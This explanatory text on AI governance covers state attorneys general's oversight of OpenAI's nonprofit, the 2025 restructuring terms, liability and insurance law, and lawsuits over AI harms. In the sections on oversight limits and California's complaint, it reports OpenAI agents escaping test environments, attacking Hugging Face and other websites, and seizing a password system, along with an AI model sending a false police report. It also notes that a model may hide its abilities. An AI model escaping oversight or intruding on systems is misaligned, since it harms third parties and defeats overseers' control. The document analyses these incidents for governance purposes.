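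## State attorneys general as guardians of a charity's purpose

The attorneys general can insist on those quarterly meetings only because OpenAI began as a charity. A company has shareholders who can sue if its directors cheat them, but a charity has no owners. Its donors have given their money away, and the people it should help are often impossible to list. Suppose a donor leaves a building for a children's clinic, and the trustees rent it cheaply to one trustee's nephew. Some children have lost their clinic, but nobody can identify them, and they are unlikely to sue.

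The law lets the attorney general sue on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) cites a state law that gives the office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. The law also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, so both attorneys general oversee it.

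Anyone can raise the alarm, in McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, when a charity seems to stray from its purpose, but the attorney general is the only official in each state who can act on it. Members of the public usually can't sue, because courts want a plaintiff who has more at stake than everybody else. Directors can sue fellow directors, and in California an outsider can sue as a "relator" with the attorney general's permission. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, asked for that permission. The attorney general refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), and Musk continued with his own lawsuit. Limiting who can sue protects charities from lawsuits by business rivals, but if an attorney general is too busy or too cautious to act, a charity's purpose may have no defender.

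Attorneys general have other powers over companies, which are easy to confuse with this one.

| | Charity supervision | Consumer protection | Safety regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the directors serving the charity's purpose? | Did the business deceive people or treat them unfairly? | Did the developer do what the safety law requires? |
| Applies to | Charities, and companies through the charities that control them | Almost any business | Developers the law covers |
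| Example | The 2025 agreements with OpenAI | Florida's suit against OpenAI in June 2026, alleging deceptive practices | California's SB 53 |

A company could tell its customers the truth and obey every safety law while its directors used a charity's assets to enrich themselves. An attorney general could deal with that through the power to supervise charities, but not through consumer protection or safety law. Supervising a charity doesn't let an attorney general penalise its subsidiary just for building something dangerous, though. They would have to show that the charity's directors had betrayed its purpose.

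States with no special role in OpenAI's charity have also acted. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company for a coalition of 42 states. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter about the attack on Hugging Face. California's lawsuit of November 2026 names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, but it rests on unfair-competition and nuisance law.

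### How OpenAI's first plan failed

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI wanted to restructure. OpenAI published its plan that December. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a rich minority shareholder with no say over AI. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the attorneys general would also have lost nearly all their oversight of the company, because their authority over it comes only through the nonprofit.

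Former OpenAI employees objected to the restructuring in a court brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. They called the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard" and said it had helped OpenAI recruit and keep staff. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to block the restructuring, have the charity's assets valued properly and give them to charities independent of OpenAI.

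On 5 May OpenAI conceded the main point and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. Ten days later its lawyers replied to the petition, writing that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. That was correct in May, but the petitioners had written in April, when OpenAI's published plan would have ended that control.

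OpenAI's lawyers had a better argument about the assets. They said the nonprofit's main assets were its claims on the for-profit's earnings. It had acquired some of these in 2019 in exchange for other assets, at a price based on an independent valuation, so the charity had lost nothing. This answers the charge that OpenAI had already given its assets away, but it leaves open whether the next exchange would be fair. OpenAI also said it wanted to restructure because many investors had turned it down over its unusual structure.

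Jennings's office says that she and Bonta prompted the reversal. OpenAI largely agrees. In a statement carried by MLex's *OpenAI announces public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC* (2025), it acknowledged making several changes after talks with them. The two attorneys general got this result without going to court. They had leverage while the deal was pending because investors were waiting and a lawsuit could have delayed it for years. Fortune (2025) described Delaware's consent as a critical regulatory hurdle. Much of that leverage disappeared when the deal closed on 28 October 2025.

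### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's memorandum has 28 numbered clauses. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" on nearly the same terms. The table lists the main terms.

| Subject | Commitment | Could a court tell whether OpenAI had kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | Directors consider only the mission, and the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Only with evidence of the directors' reasons |
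| Board appointments | The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can remove them | Yes |
| Separate directors | Within a year, the committee's chair and at least one other Foundation director stay off the Group's board | Yes |
| Independence | Most of the Group's directors are independent, as judged by the Group's board | Hardly |
| Notice | The attorney general hears 21 days before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for itself | Yes |
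| Information | Foundation directors meet the attorney general twice a year and Group executives quarterly; the Group reports publicly every year | Yes, though not whether the information was any good |

Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, so Attorney General Bonta would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to do what it promised. The terms apply only to the parties, which are the attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation, so if the Group's executives stopped coming to the meetings, a judge would probably have to order the Foundation to use its power over the Group's directors.

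Bonta also made his consent depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI misled him about something important, he could challenge the restructuring itself. The restructuring would be hard to undo, though, because OpenAI raised another $122 billion from investors in March 2026. Independently of the agreements, either attorney general can sue the nonprofit's directors for breaching their fiduciary duties. Not For Private Gain argues that they could sue if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

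That would be difficult to prove. Directors who approve a risky model because it will make money are unlikely to say so in the minutes. Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general make the committee record its reasons when it made each important decision, but the memorandum has no such clause. Also, the duty to consider only the mission applies to directors, but employees make most safety decisions. When staff on call let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June 2026, the directors may have had no decision to make.

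Twenty-one days' notice gives an attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto a transaction. During that time, Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. This applies only to transactions that require notice, so his office would have to pay for its own expert on whether a model is safe.

No clause requires OpenAI to report a safety incident. OpenAI must give Bonta "timely information about its operations", but it is unclear whether a court would decide that this includes agents getting onto the internet. California's charity law is stronger, because it lets the attorney general order people to produce records under oath to check whether a charity is carrying out its purpose. These powers don't guarantee cooperation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta has accused OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

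A court could easily enforce the promise to publish OpenAI's Charter, but publication alone does little. In the Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and to help that project. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But the commitment to stop competing and help isn't in the Group's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain argues that it doesn't legally bind the company.

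The memorandum is stricter about reporting than Delaware law. As Ebrahim (2026) correctly states, it requires OpenAI Group to issue "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress toward its mission.

### Whether the terms are weak

In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Jennings likewise said that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". Ebrahim objects that a public benefit corporation's board decides how to weigh the interests it must consider. This is true of most of OpenAI Group's decisions, but on safety the agreements require the directors to consider only the mission.

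Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from OpenAI's previous structure. The losses go beyond control of daily business. Since the restructuring, AGI is no longer reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI.

The attorneys general and their critics mostly agree about the terms, but the attorneys general compare them with what OpenAI proposed in 2024, while the critics compare them with what it had promised since 2019. Bonta and Jennings could have insisted on the old structure and gone to court. But they might have lost, and if they had won, OpenAI might have run short of money while companies with no charitable purpose carried on, so settling was reasonable. It is harder to see why they accepted two boards with nearly the same members, since separate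 boards would have done the investors little harm.

### The comparison with Health Net

Ebrahim contrasts OpenAI with Health Net, a Californian health insurer that changed from a nonprofit into a for-profit company in 1992. In that case, he reports, 80% of the equity went to an independent foundation, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit got 26%.

In their reply to the petition, OpenAI's lawyers rejected comparisons with health care conversions. They argued that the nonprofit was not converting into anything, and that the earlier cases relied on a statute about health facilities. The first point is fair, because the nonprofit still exists and still appoints the company's directors. The second point concerns an attorney general's authority and doesn't settle how much a charity should receive.

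The percentages are hard to compare. Health Net had no outside shareholders before it converted, so its whole value belonged to charity. OpenAI had been selling capped claims on its profits since 2019. Its nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity, plus the right to all profits above the caps. The 26% stake is a fair exchange only if it is worth at least as much as those two interests combined.

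Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually made $1 trillion in profit, the charity's old right to everything above the caps would have brought it nothing, while a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI made $10 trillion, the old right would have brought $9 trillion and the stake $2.6 trillion. The stake is better for the charity if profits are below about $1.35 trillion and worse if they are higher. The charity has therefore swapped a claim that pays only if AI becomes extremely profitable for one that also pays at lower profits. But OpenAI's founders had worried most about the extremely profitable case. The Foundation's right to further shares would reduce the charity's shortfall in that case by an unknown amount, because OpenAI has not fully disclosed the terms of that right or of the old caps.

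Ebrahim's comparison is more informative about independence. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, also wants an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets. However, an independent charity may still lack power over the company. The foundation could spend its money freely, but by the mid-1990s its shares in Health Net's parent company carried no vote, so it couldn't overrule the insurer's managers. OpenAI's Foundation can overrule the company on safety, but it isn't independent, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

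### The first year

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain checked twenty of OpenAI's commitments against public information. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, which outsiders couldn't confirm. It considered three potentially breached and one partly met, and couldn't yet judge the other three. It identified no definite breach.

One of the three potential breaches concerned the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain cited the Hugging Face incident, but a monitoring failure is weak evidence of what directors were thinking. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the early warnings.

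The *OpenAI Report Card*, which appeared a month later, is harsher, and some of its claims don't match the memorandum. It repeats Gioino's claim that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission, but the wording that changed was in a tax form. The memorandum keeps the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Jennings's office describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

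The memorandum doesn't mention staff for the committee, although the report card also treats staffing it as the Foundation's duty under the memorandum. The memorandum requires the Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The memorandum therefore allowed the Foundation to ask for a team of safety experts at any time. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money.

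It is also unclear whether Paul Christiano's appointment meets both agreements. He clearly counts under Jennings's terms, but California's clause calls for "at least one current" director besides the committee's chair. That could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025 and would have had to leave the Group's board, whereas Christiano joined later. A judge would probably consider the clause's purpose, which Christiano serves as well as anyone.

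The report card is more convincing about conflicts of interest. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. These ties may not breach anything, because the memorandum lets the Group's board decide which of its own members are independent.

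OpenAI has evidence that the committee uses its power. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. The public doesn't know which models these were or whether the delays came before the agreement. In March, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would support independent testing of AI models.

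Taylor's testimony at the same trial was less reassuring. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Yet the OpenAI Foundation says that it controls the company and that the Safety and Security Committee is its own. If Taylor, as its chair, thinks of it mainly as a grantmaker, the foundation may be slow to use that control.

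The annual report will be the simplest commitment to check. OpenAI had published none by September 2026 and does not appear to have published one since 28 October, the first anniversary of its restructuring. It could argue that "at least annually" gives it until the end of the calendar year. After that, a missing report would be the easiest breach for an attorney general to prove.

### The limits of this power

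No charity controls Google, Meta or Anthropic, so an attorney general has no charitable purpose to enforce there, however dangerous their models are. Future founders are also unlikely to set up their organisations as charities now that they have seen what OpenAI had to negotiate before it could restructure.

The arrangement could end even at OpenAI. The Foundation controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up with 21 days' notice to the attorneys general. The California memorandum ends if OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing, and voters may elect an attorney general with less interest in AI. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive a stock market listing, which the company reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

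The two states also benefit from keeping OpenAI. The California memorandum records that the company provides thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, and in its first clause OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in the state. That promise helps California but has little to do with benefiting all of humanity. Delaware earns a large share of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. It is harder for an attorney general to threaten a charity that the state doesn't want to lose, though none of this shows that Bonta or Jennings were lenient with OpenAI.

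OpenAI also has far more money and expertise than its supervisors. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, many times what Delaware spends in a year. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to assess the restructuring, but experts who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities are harder to find than bankers. Both offices also have to handle criminal cases and defend their states in court. The Hugging Face incident lasted ten weeks, from the first unauthorised message to OpenAI's public admission, so it could have begun and ended between two quarterly meetings.

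## Courts and liability

If an attorney general can't persuade a company to change its conduct, they can ask a judge to intervene. Courts can make an organisation compensate the people it has harmed, or issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop. They can also force an organisation to hand over internal documents and make its executives answer questions under oath. If a company disobeys an order, a judge can fine it every day until it complies.

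Courts act only when somebody brings a case, usually after the harm has happened, and they decide only the questions that the case raises.

### What a plaintiff must prove

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and wipes a hospital's appointment records. The hospital could sue the developer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. If the court applied strict liability instead, the developer would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. The state could bring a public nuisance claim, arguing that such tests endanger everyone who depends on computers. If the developer had told customers that its agents couldn't reach the internet, the state could sue over that false statement even if the agent had damaged nothing.

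| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | What the plaintiff need not prove | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, which caused harm | Intent | Compensation |
| Strict liability | An abnormally dangerous activity or a defective product caused harm | Carelessness | Compensation |
| Public nuisance | The defendant helped cause a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | Loss to a particular person, if the state sues | An order to remove the danger or pay for its removal |
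| Deceptive practice | The defendant's statements were likely to mislead people | In a suit by California, that anyone believed them or lost money | An order to stop, penalties and repayment |

In negligence cases, courts often have to decide how much care is reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if it costs less than the possible harm multiplied by its probability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), he had ruled against a tugboat company whose tugs missed a storm warning because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it.

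Negligence law also excludes many of the losses an AI agent might cause. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued for lost income. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had neither injured the owners nor damaged their property. If an AI agent's cyberattack stopped a payment system, thousands of shops could likewise lose a day's sales and have no negligence claim.

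Strict liability would avoid the argument over whether an organisation took reasonable care. But courts reserve it mainly for defective products and a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and they haven't settled whether either category covers testing a frontier AI model.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Liability lets a company choose its own precautions but makes it pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to choose well. A regulator instead tells the company which precautions to take. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the better approach depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

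Liability works better than regulation when the company understands the risk and the regulator doesn't, because a poorly informed regulator will demand the wrong precautions. AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does. However, they may not know enough to choose the right precautions either, since Anthropic told investors that it might become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended. Liability also costs less to run when accidents are rare, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to be paid every year.

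Shavell's other two factors favour regulating catastrophic risks. A company has little to fear from the courts if its victims can't tell who harmed them. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but other organisations may never discover that an AI agent has entered theirs. A company that couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster also has too little reason to prevent one.

Shavell concluded that a society should often use both regulation and liability. He thought a company that obeys the regulator should sometimes still be liable for harm, because it may know of a danger the regulator has missed.

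### When the harm exceeds the company's worth

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $5 billion a year. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $0.5 billion a year. A safeguard that removed this risk for $2 billion a year would bring society a net gain of $3 billion a year, but would leave the owners at least $1.5 billion a year worse off.

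By Judge Hand's reasoning, the company would be negligent if it didn't buy the safeguard, because the $2 billion cost is less than the $5 billion in expected harm. But a court could collect only $500 billion after the disaster, so a company that considered only its owners' money would take the risk. The same limit would apply under strict liability.

The limit also affects which safeguards a company chooses. If another safeguard couldn't prevent the accident but would reduce the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, it would be worth $4 billion a year to society but nothing to the owners, who would lose the whole company either way.

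Executives may have reasons besides the threat of a lawsuit to avoid a catastrophe, since they may care about more than money and it could kill them too. They may give those reasons less weight if they think a rival will take the same risk anyway.

### Insurance, shared funds and punitive damages

One way around the limit is to require the company to buy insurance for the full harm. An insurer would charge it at least $5 billion a year without the safeguard and very little with it, so the company would save money by spending the $2 billion. This would work only if the insurer understood the risk, checked that the safeguard was in place and could pay $5 trillion.

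No insurer could pay that much. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had less than $1 trillion of capital between them in 2025. If the law required $1 trillion of insurance, the insurer and the company together could lose $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss would be $1.5 billion a year. That still wouldn't justify a $2 billion safeguard, which would require them to have at least $2 trillion at stake.

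Nuclear operators in the United States insure one another against part of the risk of an accident. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build reactors if an accident could ruin them. Each operator now buys $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, all operators must contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. After a serious accident, victims don't have to prove negligence. In return, the operators' liability is capped at that total, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

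Insurers paid about $71 million over the accident at Three Mile Island, well within the limit set by the US Price-Anderson Act. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 23.4 trillion yen, roughly ten times what the Act's fund could pay. The Act therefore provides quick and fairly certain compensation for a moderate accident, but it does little to make a company pay for the worst accidents because it limits liability.

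A similar fund for AI would have fewer, richer members. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in spring 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), and Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it sold its shares that November. Their combined value would cover less than half of $5 trillion, and their shares would probably be worth much less after such a disaster.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, when an AI system causes harm that could easily have been much worse. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still had the money.

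In the example, the company ignores $4.5 billion of expected harm a year. If a near miss led to a successful lawsuit every two years on average, each judgment would have to include $9 billion in punitive damages to make up the difference, which a company worth $500 billion could pay.

American courts would rarely allow a $9 billion award for a near miss today. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, punitive damages would usually have to be less than $100 million. A company that expected to pay $9 billion for every near miss would also have a strong reason not to look for them, so the penalty for concealing one would have to be even larger.

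### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He argues in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. His allegations remain unproven.

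One of the two laws Bonta relies on, California's Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds that he accuses OpenAI of not setting up the continuous monitoring described in its own safety framework. A company that breaks a promise in its framework can therefore face a deception claim as well as a fine under SB 53.

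Bonta's other claim is public nuisance. A break-in at one company doesn't obviously interfere with a right that everyone shares, especially as Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. He therefore needs to show a wider danger. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other alleged targets, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one alleged incident, agents gained control of the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents allegedly reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

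Earlier nuisance cases suggest a lot will depend on how much control OpenAI had. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company didn't control the drugs after it sold them. OpenAI was running the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face, so the case is more like one against a factory that pollutes a river. California's courts have also accepted broader nuisance claims than Oklahoma's. They held three companies responsible for lead paint in homes because the companies had promoted it knowing it was dangerous, and the case was settled for $305 million in 2019.

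Bonta didn't sue for negligence, although his public argument sounds like it. At a press conference, he summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Barmann reports that the state wants damages, but in the complaint it asks for penalties and court orders. Hugging Face would have to sue separately to be compensated for its losses.

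California wants OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. But a court could count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for hundreds of thousands of violations in its misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

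The profit from testing a model that OpenAI never sold would also be hard to calculate, so the most important remedy is likely to be an order to change how OpenAI tests its models. A judge could forbid certain tests until OpenAI met specified conditions, which would give the court the power to stop them. But the judge would have to decide what monitoring is adequate and rely on experts to check it.

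Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. In the complaint, he says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Even so, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to his office, only 27 of which it had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath, and a judge can review disputed redactions.

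OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. The tugboat case suggests that other companies' failures don't excuse OpenAI's, but they may help it argue that nobody yet knows how to prevent such incidents. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards since the attack. These may help OpenAI more, because an injunction concerns future conduct and a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made.

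The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these claims yet. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### What Musk v. Altman revealed

Elon Musk's lawsuit failed, but it revealed information about OpenAI that years of public filings had not. Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose and enriching themselves. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring, and he asked for $150 billion in damages, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

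Musk's case was difficult from the start. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that donors who dislike how a charity later spends their money can generally only stop giving, unless the charity lied to obtain the gift. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, including a claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. Musk said he would appeal.

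The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Time limits for suing usually start when plaintiffs know or should know about the wrong, so a public filing may trigger them even if the plaintiffs never read it. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, which is one advantage of having a public official enforce a charity's purpose.

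The trial revealed much more about insiders' finances than OpenAI's tax filings had, because the filings left out who held profits interests and how much they were worth. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, or 3.5% of the company. He had written "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" in private notes from September 2017, when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit.

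Altman holds no direct shares in OpenAI, but he could gain from its business decisions through his stakes in other companies. Musk's lawyer presented a list of Altman's holdings, worth more than $2 billion in total, in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The Law Reporters' *Altman Holds Stakes Worth Over $2B in Companies Linked to OpenAI* puts his stake in the fusion energy company Helion at $1.7 billion and his stake in the payments company Stripe at $633 million. OpenAI has been discussing buying power from Helion, and Altman left Helion's board in March because the two companies were looking to work together. Brockman also disclosed a stake in Helion, according to The American Bazaar.

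These stakes don't prove that any deal was bad for OpenAI. Altman denied that they had influenced the company's decisions and testified that he stayed out of discussions where he might have a conflict, according to Outlook Business. The list of holdings can't confirm that, but the minutes of the relevant meetings might. A week before the list appeared in court, a committee of the US House of Representatives requested OpenAI's policies on conflicts of interest. Ten state attorneys general have also asked the SEC to scrutinise Altman's dealings, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

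The trial also produced evidence about oversight inside OpenAI, including Kolter's testimony about delayed models. Former directors testified that they dismissed Altman in 2023 partly for "resistance to board oversight" (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

A society can't rely on lawsuits like this one for information, because few people can afford them. Musk is the world's richest person, and he owned a competing AI company that might have gained from the result. Most lawsuits settle before trial, and many of the documents then stay secret.

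### Suits over harm to ChatGPT users

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him instructions for ending his life, according to AM 860 The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. By November 2026 at least eight states had also sued OpenAI, accusing it of harming children and of deceiving adults with a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

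Florida combined all four kinds of claim in June 2026, when it sued for negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices, among other claims, and asked for penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. That would let victims collect from his fortune as well as the company's, and it would give him a personal financial reason to be careful, because the company's limited liability would no longer protect his money.

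Families have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, which is difficult if someone was already unwell. Companies may also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech and fall outside product liability law. A federal judge in Florida rejected that argument at an early stage in May 2025, when she let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

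Liability is better suited to harm suffered by individual ChatGPT users than to catastrophes. Victims or their families usually know which product the victim used, chat records preserve much of the evidence, and OpenAI can afford to pay damages. If enough families win, OpenAI will have a financial reason to make ChatGPT safer before more people are hurt.

### When a court can act before the harm

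A court can act before a disaster happens. In an emergency, a judge can decide within days to order a company to stop, and hold a full hearing later. But the plaintiff has to know about the danger in time and persuade the judge that it is real and imminent.

Showing a court how likely a disaster is can be especially hard when it has never happened. In 2008 two men asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, fearing it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The court dismissed the case, and an appeals court agreed in 2010, ruling that a speculative fear of future harm didn't give anyone the right to sue. Physicists had good reasons to think the collider was safe, but the same rule could block a lawsuit over a well-founded fear if the plaintiff couldn't show how likely the disaster was.

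Four nonprofits are asking a California court to act before an AI catastrophe. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days before Bonta's complaint, names as defendants Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The nonprofits argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they can't reliably control.

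The nonprofits have better evidence than the collider's opponents, because much of it comes from the companies. The nonprofits quote executives' warnings about human extinction and cite incidents that have already happened, such as a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. A near miss can therefore help in court even if it did little damage. But a false police report doesn't show that a catastrophe is close, and a judge can't use an executive's guess about the coming decades to decide which test to stop this week.

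The nonprofits must also show they have a right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by spending staff time responding to the practice it challenges. An attorney general doesn't have to meet it.

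If the nonprofits succeed, the judge, like any other overseer, could restrict too much or too little. A broad order could hold back useful medical research along with dangerous experiments, and it would bind only the five companies, leaving their competitors free to continue. A narrow order might not cover the model that causes the disaster.

A court can act early more easily if the law already requires a safety check. In 1984 scientists at the University of California planned to spray potato plants with genetically modified bacteria to protect them from frost. A federal judge stopped the experiment, and an appeals court upheld that part of his order in 1985 because the National Institutes of Health had approved the experiment without properly assessing its effects on the environment. The opponents had to prove only that the agency's assessment was inadequate, not that the bacteria were dangerous.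 The scientists ran the test in 1987, and it did no known harm.

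## Regulators that inspect, license and stop

A judge could halt the potato experiment in 1984 only because a federal agency had to approve it first. Such an agency, called a regulator, has continuing legal power over an activity. Unlike a court, it can act without a lawsuit, and unlike an embedded evaluator, it doesn't need the company's invitation.

### Four powers

Regulators have four main powers. Licensing makes an activity illegal until the regulator approves it. Inspection lets officials enter a site and check what happens there. Standard-setting means writing binding rules, such as one for calculating the size of a valve. An emergency power lets a regulator stop an activity at once and hold the full hearing afterwards.

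Any of these could have helped at the chemical plant with the undersized relief valve. A standard could have required a worst-case calculation, and a licensing engineer could have redone that calculation before the plant opened. An inspector could have asked who last checked the calculation. An emergency order could have cancelled the batch due in three weeks.

| Power | Does it let the regulator see the problem? | Can it change the outcome? | Does it work before the harm? |
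|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | No; the rule covers only problems somebody foresaw | Only if somebody enforces the rule | Yes, unless the technology outruns the rule |
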